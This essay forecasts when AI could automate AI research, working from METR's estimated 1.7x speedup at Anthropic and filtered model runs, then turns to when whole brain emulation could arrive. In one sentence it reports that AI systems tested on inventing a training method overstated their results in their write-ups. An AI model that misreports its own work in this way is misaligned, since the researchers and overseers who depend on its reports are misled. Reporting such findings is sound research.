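To turn METR's 1.7x estimate into a date, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but used only the simulations with a speedup near 1.7x in November 2026. The speedup varies between simulations because each has its own random inputs. The SAR dates in the remaining simulations form the new distribution.

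Filtering the runs by their speedup moves the date so far because the runs that remain tend to have several favourable inputs at once, such as quickly improving taste and a weak limit from experiments, and these inputs also make later progress faster. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 runs reach SAR by the end of 2027, and 40 of the 1,000 have a speedup of 1.7x in November 2026. If 32 of those 40 reach SAR by the end of 2027, filtering raises the chance from 15% to 80%.

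The group's real model had already shown this effect. In Lifland's December simulations, doublings shortened at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs and in about 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

After filtering, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Adding a condition that the speedup had been 1.2x in May 2026 moved the date later, because most runs that reach 1.7x in November are then growing faster than those two figures imply. Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

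| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The straight-line extension of taste is probably the most informative of these. It assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027, so the forecast does not depend entirely on the loop. However, nearly all the methods use recent data from Anthropic, and several use figures that its employees supplied. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, those methods will all be wrong in the same direction.

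The filter also treats 1.7x as a fact. Suppose instead that evidence like METR's would turn up 80% of the time if the true speedup were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Starting from a 4% chance of such a speedup, Bayes' rule gives

*0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%*.

In that case, three quarters of the forecast should still come from slower runs. If the evidence would appear only 2% of the time with a lower speedup, about 63% of the forecast should come from faster runs. The 4% starting share for faster runs should not be given too much weight either, since the model that produced it may have been wrong.

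Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had missed the acceleration. Filtering the runs is a sensible repair if the inputs were wrong, but if the equations were wrong, the surviving runs match November 2026 for the wrong reasons and their dates for SAR deserve little trust. The team published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their own forecast, that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, is less aggressive than the filtered median.

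### How solid is the 1.7x?

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were meant to withhold material that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on new models, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

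The redactions affect some figures more than others. The 1.9x ratio comes from a published curve, but the 80% share, and therefore the 1.7x, depends on METR's reading of documents that outsiders cannot see. METR called the share a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of it.

The 1.9x is uncertain too. Brinsa notes that the 95% interval covers only the error in each system's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With systems from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its systems to the tests less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025,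 which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

The next table shows what these doubts do to the speedup from AI:

| Overall pace compared with the past | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 3x (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.6x | 2.0x |

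At the low end, the report would contain little new information. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz.

The graph could also show a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace. If a company trains one unusually large system, its scores jump once and then keep rising at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's public systems could fit this pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but that its unreleased systems rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a faster trend, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted well. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a single larger system, though progress still speeds up by more than half in this version.

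Other evidence from inside Anthropic supports a large speedup. In August, the company's public risk report put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July systems was low, but finds it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This evidence comes from the same company and the same reviewers, so it adds less than an independent measurement would, but it makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of one index.

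AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's progress noticeably, but it is quite uncertain whether the factor is nearer 1.3 or 2. A forecaster who filters simulations by whether they match this speedup should try the whole range, because runs that match 1.3x would give a much later date than runs that match 1.7x.

### Can AI do research by itself?

AI can speed up human researchers without replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described early signs of this. One researcher explained that people now try many ideas they used to skip because coding one took a day or two. This is a large gain, but a human still chooses the ideas.

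*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of the missing skill by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked AI systems that had never seen it to invent something equally good. The systems could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both systems overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer systems did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

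Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

Both experiments are small, covering one method and two questions between them, so they cannot show how AI would do across all of AI research. Human researchers also fail at most of what they try. The systems Anthropic uses internally may be better than the ones in these tests. In August, Halstead also cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, on tasks whose answers could be checked.

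The two experiments do not contradict the 1.7x estimate, since AI can save researchers much of their time without inventing anything. They matter more for the February 2027 date, because in the median filtered simulation AI already had the taste of a median researcher at the company by September 2026. An AI with that much taste, the ability to do its own engineering and a generous budget should have done better than 15%, unless this method was unusually hard to find. So either the tests understate AI's taste, or the filtered runs match today's speedup by assuming too much taste. If the runs assume too much, SAR is further away than they indicate, even if METR's estimate of the speedup is right.

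Mowshowitz had already expected the acceleration, so METR's report changed his mind less than it changed the forecasters'. In mid-November he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR had arrived by the end of 2028. He is cautious because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to large differences in the date. The simulations are sensitive in the same way, and a year of data from one company is too little to measure the acceleration precisely.

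## How can a date for whole brain emulation be modelled?

With no single trend to extend, forecasters can model a date for whole brain emulation (WBE) by listing everything an emulation needs, estimating a date for each item, and taking the latest one. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simulation of this kind in 2014. He took many of its inputs from a 2008 roadmap he had written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

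### How much detail does an emulation need?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) draws on a two-day workshop of experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, held in Oxford in May 2007. It divides emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

The difficulty of each part depends on how much detail the model must include. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying its logic operations, without simulating the electric currents in its circuits, because small changes in the currents do not affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. If brains also have scale separation, an emulation can ignore everything below a certain size, but if they don't, whole brain emulation may be impossible.

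The roadmap has 11 levels of detail, from a high-level description of how the mind processes information (level 1) down to quantum physics (level 11). Each level from 4 to 10 adds something to the one before:

| Level | What the emulation tracks | Operations a second | Affordable for $1 million, slower trend | Affordable for $1 million, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | when each neuron fires, and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
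| 5 | voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | how proteins have combined | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | where in the cell those combinations are | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. The computer updates each one 10,000 times a second, and each update takes 1,000 operations, for a total of 10²² operations a second. This is ten million times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for matching what a brain can do.

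The two trends come from past prices. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. A project with $1 billion could therefore start before the dates in the table, by 19 years on the ordinary-computer trend or 11 years on the supercomputer trend. The roadmap's inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the published figure, but correcting this would delay the date by only four to six years.

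At the workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll on which level would be enough. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two people thought a simpler model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The neuroscientist John Fiala argued that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, and that a full emulation would probably need level 6.

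The poll is weak evidence, since the roadmap thanks only 13 participants and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation probably think it feasible. Even if the participants were right, the date would still be uncertain, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computation as level 4. It would therefore arrive 45 years later on the slower trend and 25 years later on the faster one.

Recent prices favour the slower trend. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, and that this figure grows by 49% a year. If an emulation could use the parts of the chip designed for the matrix arithmetic in AI, then at 16 bits per operation the chips for level 4 would cost about $11 million, falling to $1 million in about 2032. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online post from 2026, it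 could not use those parts, which leaves 67 trillion operations a second on an Nvidia H100 chip. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per chip, level 4 would then cost nearly $390 million. If this kind of performance per dollar also improves by 49% a year, the cost will reach $1 million in about 2040, close to the 2042 in the table.

### One run of the simulation

The roadmap gives a separate date for each level, trend and budget. To combine them into one distribution, and to include scanning and neuroscience, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used Monte Carlo simulation. Each run has five steps:

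1. The computer picks a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5) with a spread of about one level. This fixes the computation needed to run the emulation in real time.
2. It picks a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of $1–10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It picks a future path for the price of computing. The hardware date is the year in which the budget first buys enough.
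4. It picks a year within the next 30 in which researchers begin serious work on scanning whole brains and interpreting the scans.
5. It picks how long scanning and neuroscience each take from that year.

WBE arrives at the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

For the price paths, Sandberg used historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Each run draws a new set of points from these data, with some points appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits an S-shaped curve to them. An S-curve rises quickly and then levels off, which allows for physical limits on computers. By 2100 the fitted curves differ enormously, with the middle 90% ranging from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. To reach the top of that range, a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of a computer that stores each bit in a single atom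 and runs at the physical limit for such machines. These absurd runs do little harm to the forecast, because in them computers become fast enough for WBE long before 2100.

In Sandberg's model, scanning takes ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten years. About one draw in six is negative, and the model drops the minus sign. Sandberg chose an average of ten years because he considers scanning an engineering problem on about the scale of the project to sequence the human genome. For neuroscience he used a standard deviation of 30 years. He thought it was probably impossible to do better, because researchers will not know which past projects resemble this one until they have learned a lot about the problem, and by then it will be too late for the comparison to help.

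An invented run shows how the dates combine. Suppose the computer draws level 5, which needs 10²² operations a second, and a budget of $100 million. The project then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second per dollar, and on this run's price path it gets them in 2058. Research starts in 2027, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 24. The first row of the table gives the result, and each later row changes one draw, assuming that prices improve tenfold every six years:

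| Draw | Hardware | Scanning | Neuroscience | WBE arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2058 | 2039 | 2051 | 2058 |
| Budget of $1 billion | 2052 | 2039 | 2051 | 2052 |
| Level 4 | 2034 | 2039 | 2051 | 2051 |
| Neuroscience takes 40 years | 2058 | 2039 | 2067 | 2067 |

Emulating the brain at level 4 instead of level 5 cuts the computation ten-thousandfold, but WBE arrives only seven years earlier because the project then has to wait for neuroscience. The project could afford the level 4 hardware in 2034, for the full $100 million, but nobody knows how to build an emulation until 2051. By then the same computing power costs about $150,000, so a million dollars is enough to run six or seven emulations from the start.

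### Waiting for the slowest step

A project that needs several things will usually finish later than the date forecast for any one of them. Suppose that hardware, scanning and neuroscience each independently have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, each would need about a 79% chance of being ready.

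If the date for each of the three steps follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, the median date for WBE is 2062. Using the latest of the three medians instead gives 2050, 12 years too early. The effect is even stronger for early dates. Each step has a 16% chance of being ready by 2035, but there is only a 0.4% chance that all three will be.

The calculation changes if the steps depend on one another. If all three were always ready in the same year, the chance by 2050 would be 50%. In a review of AI timeline models, Epoch AI criticized Sandberg for treating the steps as independent, since better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. The criticism is partly right. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience start in the same year, so their dates are already linked, but progress in one does not speed up the other. Sandberg himself suggested adding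 that link, which would make WBE arrive earlier.

Taking the latest date also assumes that the steps can run in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in the roadmap that they mostly can, because work on most of the technologies can begin before the others are finished. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that testing has to happen in order. Researchers need working models of neurons before they can learn much from emulating a mouse, and they need a successful mouse emulation before they risk an expensive human scan. The durations of consecutive steps add up, so in the invented run, doing the 12 years of scanning after the 24 years of neuroscience would give 2063, later than the hardware date. The steps can probably overlap in part, since researchers can improve their microscopes during the earlier steps but can't validate an emulation before they build it.

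### The results

Sandberg ran the simulation 100,000 times. Of the runs in which WBE arrives, a quarter reach it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. He put the chance of arrival before 2040 at 2.4%, which is low because three things would all have to go quickly.

In the other 20% of runs, WBE never arrives, because the price of computing levels off before any project can afford enough of it. The 2064 median is therefore conditional on WBE arriving. Across all runs, the chance of WBE by 2064 is 40%, and linear interpolation between the published dates puts the median at about 2072. Epoch AI's review lists an 88% chance by 2100 for this model. That figure must also be conditional, since only 80% of runs ever succeed, and the unconditional chance is about 70%.

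The 20% chance that WBE never arrives doesn't cover the chance that Sandberg's assumptions are false. He assumed that a computer can reproduce what a brain does, that a scan can pick up everything relevant, and that neuroscientists will eventually learn to interpret it. He thought nobody could estimate the chance that at least one of these is false. A forecaster who puts that chance at 30% should give WBE only a 56% chance of ever arriving (0.7 × 0.8). This moves the unconditional median to about 2100 without any change to the simulation.

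Hardware is the last step in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Scanning rarely comes last partly because Sandberg's model starts it in the same year as neuroscience, usually gives it less time, and puts no limit on its cost. The result is therefore poor evidence that scanning is easy. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) identified the shortage of biological data, rather than computing speed, as the main obstacle.

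How much warning people would get depends partly on which step comes last. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse emulation needs about a thousandth of the computation of a human one, so if hardware were the only obstacle, mouse emulations would come 11 to 19 years before human ones. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, powerful enough computers will already exist, and human WBE could soon follow a breakthrough in a field that had seemed stuck. Many copies could then run almost immediately. In a quarter of the runs of Sandberg's model, a million dollars buys several billion emulations on the day the first one works, though he was unsure how seriously to take such runs.

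### Changing the price data

Earlier versions of the model used a different history of computing prices, which the economist William Nordhaus had compiled in 2001. Sandberg published those results in an appendix. In a second appendix he replaced the S-curve with an exponential, which never levels off:

| Price data and curve | WBE never arrives | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | Usual last step |
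|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | hardware (56%) |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential | 0% | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | hardware |

All the dates assume that WBE arrives.

With the Nordhaus data, the overall chance of WBE by 2059 is about 25%, compared with roughly 31% in the main version, because only 49% of the Nordhaus runs ever succeed. The median date is still earlier with the Nordhaus data because it counts only successful runs. Computing tends to level off at a lower speed in this version, so runs that need a lot of computation never finish, and those that succeed are mostly easy ones with early dates. Since more than half the runs fail, this version has no unconditional median.

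The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, objected to the S-curve on his blog, Overcoming Bias. With this curve, the cost of computing eventually stops falling for good, and in the version he was discussing it was close to its floor by about 2040. The project's budget also never grows in the model. Hanson argued that these assumptions together mean that brains grown in wombs could remain cheaper than factory-made ones for eons, which he called "crazy implausible". He accepted that physical limits exist and that progress may slow down, but he doubted that it would stop while artificial computing was still much more expensive than biology, which is itself far from the best possible design.

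In the Overcoming Bias comments, one reader defended the floor by arguing that simulating even one protein accurately is extremely hard, so it may always take fewer resources to use a real protein than to compute what it does. This is a good argument for level 10 but a much weaker one for levels 4 and 5, where the emulation does not simulate individual proteins.

Hanson is probably right that some of Sandberg's "never" runs should be "very late" runs. Suppose the price of computing levels off when a project can afford only a hundredth of the computing it needs. If its budget grows by 3% a year, it can afford the rest after about 156 years. Budget growth matters much less this century. Over 50 years, 3% growth multiplies a budget by 4.4, which equals about four years of falling prices if prices fall tenfold every six years. Hanson's point about funding therefore changes the chance of WBE ever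 arriving more than it changes the median date among the successful runs.

Sandberg's exponential appendix removes the floor. Every run now succeeds eventually, as Hanson would expect, but the median moves 51 years later, to 2115. This later date does not show that Hanson was wrong, because the appendix also slows down progress. Its single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including long periods of slower growth, so it barely reflects the faster improvement after 2000, which the S-curve can fit.

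A fairer test would keep the recent growth rate and remove the floor. Sandberg tried curves made of several exponentials joined together, but he found that a curve that may bend in the future, where there are no data, can turn in any direction and still fit the past perfectly. The alternative is to assume that the latest growth rate continues forever, which he found unsatisfying. One commenter suggested using a range of possible future growth rates, and Sandberg considered asking experts where the upper limit might be. Either approach would show the uncertainty more clearly, though the numbers would still be opinions. According to the appendix, faster exponential growth would mainly make hardware less of an obstacle, so the date would depend more on the guesses about scanning and neuroscience.

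The model also leaves out energy requirements, which could make WBE arrive later. Sandberg calculated that most of the emulations in his runs would use far more power than a biological brain, and that some would need more electricity than the world currently produces.

### How much of the answer comes from the guesses?

Sandberg warned readers to take his predictions with "a great deal of salt". He wrote that the model is in many ways "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that it combines his own guesses into a date. Running the model 100,000 times makes the percentages precise but adds no evidence about brains. Only the price of computing comes from measurements, and changing how he fitted a curve to them moved the median date by half a century.

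Epoch AI's staff made the same criticism of the subjective inputs and gave the model only 3% of the weight when they combined five models of AI timelines. That weight is for predicting AGI, which does not require WBE, so it does not fairly measure how well the model predicts WBE.

The simulation still has an advantage over a bare guess, because people who disagree with Sandberg can replace the input they dispute and see how much the WBE date changes. For instance, if researchers start serious work ten years later than a given run assumes, the scanning and neuroscience dates both come ten years later, but WBE is delayed only if one of them then falls after the hardware date. In the invented run, the later start would move WBE from 2058 to 2061.

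## When could whole brain emulation arrive, on present evidence?

When Sandberg built his 2014 simulation, he had to guess how long scanning and neuroscience would take. Researchers have since worked on enough small brains to give forecasters some measurements. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress in four animals and in humans. It defines an emulation as a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a simulation as one that only matches the behaviour.

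### How far researchers have got

Researchers have to record neurons in a living brain, map the wiring of a dead one, and build a model from both. The table combines the review's figures with those in Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring scanned or mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about ten individuals, complete | about 50% | crawl in a zigzag |
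| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | 70–80% | hold position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | one female and one male, complete | about 1% | reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | cover 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth of the brain | a few hundred neurons | run every neuron at 1/120 speed, with guessed wiring |

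The recordings are poorer than the percentages suggest. Researchers image the zebrafish's brain about once a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons, and they have to hold the fish's head still. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

The worm is the most informative case. There is still no convincing digital version of it, even though researchers published its wiring in 1986 and, according to Schons, a single computer chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, far more than the worm has.

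One reason is that the wiring alone doesn't determine how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on worm neurons and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not connected to.

### Data or hardware?

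*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project, concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". In Sandberg's simulation, by contrast, hardware was the last step in 56% of successful runs.

Much of the difference comes from the assumed level of detail. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with fairly simple digital neurons would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second, or some 20,000 AI chips. Sandberg's central case needed 10²², a thousand times as many. If computing prices fall tenfold every six years, the lower requirement brings the hardware date forward by 18 years. In the invented run of Sandberg's model, hardware would then be ready in 2040, well before the neuroscience.

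Hardware could become the bottleneck again if an emulation has to track molecules, since Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 needs 10²⁵ operations a second for a human brain. But that would not explain why no one has emulated a worm with only 300 neurons. At that size, level 6 needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which roughly 500 Nvidia H100 chips could supply. Researchers could afford those chips today, but they don't know what to program.

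### The flies of 2026

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It covers about 166,700 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted an earlier release of this map, so the announcement should not lead a forecaster who has read their review to move the date again.

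Programmers soon used the fly's wiring to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and did not transfer to others.

In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems made a more serious attempt, connecting a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms itself, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports 91% behavioural accuracy. The fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between its neurons.

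Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal, because the wrong brain can also produce it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a worm's wiring to control a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the body walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Tests of learning, or of how the model responds when particular neurons are silenced, would be more informative.

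### What the cost of a connectome can date

The cost of mapping a brain is the closest thing WBE has to a trend line. In 2025 dollars, it fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome in 1986 to about $100 per neuron for small-animal projects around 2024, or roughly tenfold every 17 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require a tenfold fall every three years.

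Extending both rates gives very different dates for a human connectome:

| Price per neuron | Cost of a human connectome | Date at tenfold every 17 years | Date at tenfold every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $86 billion | 2058 | 2030 |
| $0.01 | $860 million | 2092 | 2036 |

These dates are probably somewhat early, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Checking the computer's tracing of one neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse. The full cost per mouse neuron is above $1,000. Starting from $1,000 per neuron instead of $100 adds 17 years to the slower dates and three years to the faster ones.

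Some evidence supports the faster rate. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Schons now thinks one could be made for about $100 million in five years. Since the 2023 estimate, Google has released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that cuts the checking about 80-fold. Researchers can also expand brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them use ordinary light microscopes, and can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart.

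Checking made up more than 95% of the Wellcome cost estimate, so automating it brings a very large one-time saving. After that, the price can fall only as fast as the cost of preparing and imaging tissue, so the steep decline may not last until 2036.

Even an accurate price trend would predict only when a brain could be mapped, and the map would record the brain at a single moment. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, which affects how strongly it acts. Scanning also destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot scan a synapse, let the animal learn something, and scan the same synapse again. They need to know how synapses change before they can build an emulation that remembers anything, and the price per neuron does not measure progress towards that knowledge.

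Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing knowledge, but they are improving only about fivefold per decade. The best mouse recordings follow a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Following all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion, or 700 times as many. At the current rate, that is about 40 years away. Schons thinks it may not happen until late this century, if at all, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

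Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to record brain activity and map brain structure in the same small animals, work out the rule by which structure determines activity, and apply it to larger brains that they can map but not record. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows whether such a rule exists in a usable form. The arrival date probably depends most on when researchers find one, and there is no past trend from which to forecast that.

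### Schons's estimate

Schons, who led the 2025 review, nevertheless thought in 2026 that researchers could build a well-validated model of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic and gives them wide margins of error. The costs could easily be ten times higher, a mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. That could push the human date from the late 2040s to as late as the late 2090s.

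The estimate also depends on funding that nobody has promised. Schons thinks the small-animal project alone would need about $100 million, and fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. At current equipment prices, he puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, more than his figure for the entire human emulation. His date therefore assumes mapping will get several times cheaper.

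Schons expects the first human brain model, which he forecasts for the late 2040s, to be generic, built from data pooled from many brains and containing no one's memories. WBE is usually defined as a model of one particular brain, so this model would not count. A forecast for WBE should be later, and he gives no date for it.

### How few people have answered

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024. They defined WBE as a digital brain that copies the original's internal workings so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable. These were the median answers:

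| Brain | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median estimate for humans is rough, because respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, and about 230 people finished the survey.

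The answers also conflict. Even in an ideal case, where researchers have both detailed recordings and a complete structural map of the same animal, the median respondent gave a 62% chance that an emulation reproducing its long-term memory could exist in theory. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human WBE by 2200. These medians may come from different people, and the two questions are not identical, but many respondents seem to have disregarded their doubts when asked to name a year. AI researchers seem to have done the same when Grace and colleagues asked them for dates.

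Only 173 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). At one point their estimate was November 2073, half a century before the neuroscientists' median. Together, the two groups include fewer than 500 people, at most about a sixth of the number who answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Neither group has a record of successful emulation forecasts, because no emulation has happened yet.

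### What happens if AI comes first?

None of these forecasts separates a future with very capable AI from one without it. That matters a great deal, since several current forecasts expect AI that can do most research long before the 2040s. An online memo from April 2026 argues that human emulation will not arrive before AGI, and works out how quickly it could follow if AI took over the research:

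| Step | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change over time | 3–12 months | lab-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Emulate a mouse and test it | 2–4 months | a failed test may require a new scan |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps have to happen in order, so their durations add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo itself gives about six months as a very optimistic figure and more than a year as a realistic one.

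The argument for a minimum delay is good because faster thinking does not make a neuron mature sooner. Schons similarly doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. But the schedule is much weaker as an estimate of when emulation would arrive.

The memo calculates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, each combining the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another. Finishing in four months would take 48,000, and finishing in two would take 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. To keep to the schedule, somebody would have to build factories for the microscopes during the first two steps, before anyone knew whether the mouse emulation worked.

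The first step could also take far longer than a year. Nobody has worked out the full rules for how even one type of neuron changes, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types. The memo puts the cost at about $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and at $5–10 billion if researchers need a hundred million measurements. Some of the changes unfold over weeks, so checking whether an emulated mouse remembers things as a real one does after six months requires six months of data from real mice. Researchers could collect these data in advance, but only if they already knew what to measure.

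When whole brain emulation arrives also depends on demand. The memo estimates that a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and that an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. Trained AI would be cheaper than the professional. People might pay for the survival of a particular person or for scientific knowledge, but ordinary commercial demand would be weak.

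Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect a long delay between AGI and mind uploading. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 49 of them gave a 1.5% chance that human mind uploading will happen within five years of AGI. The same question, written by will_aldred (2024), stood at 1% by late 2025. That seems too low if AGI quickly leads to much more capable AI, because five years is several times the memo's schedule. It is more reasonable if the first AGI is only about as good as human researchers, or if nobody makes emulation a priority.

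### Could emulation still come first?

The memo's claim that AGI will arrive before WBE is better supported than its schedule, and it holds up even with fairly late AI dates. Forecasts from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 40% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065. The neuroscientists gave human WBE a 10% chance by 2075, presumably with most of that probability in the decade or so before 2075. If the two dates were independent, the chance that WBE arrives by 2075 and before AGI would be roughly 0.4 × 10%, or 4%.

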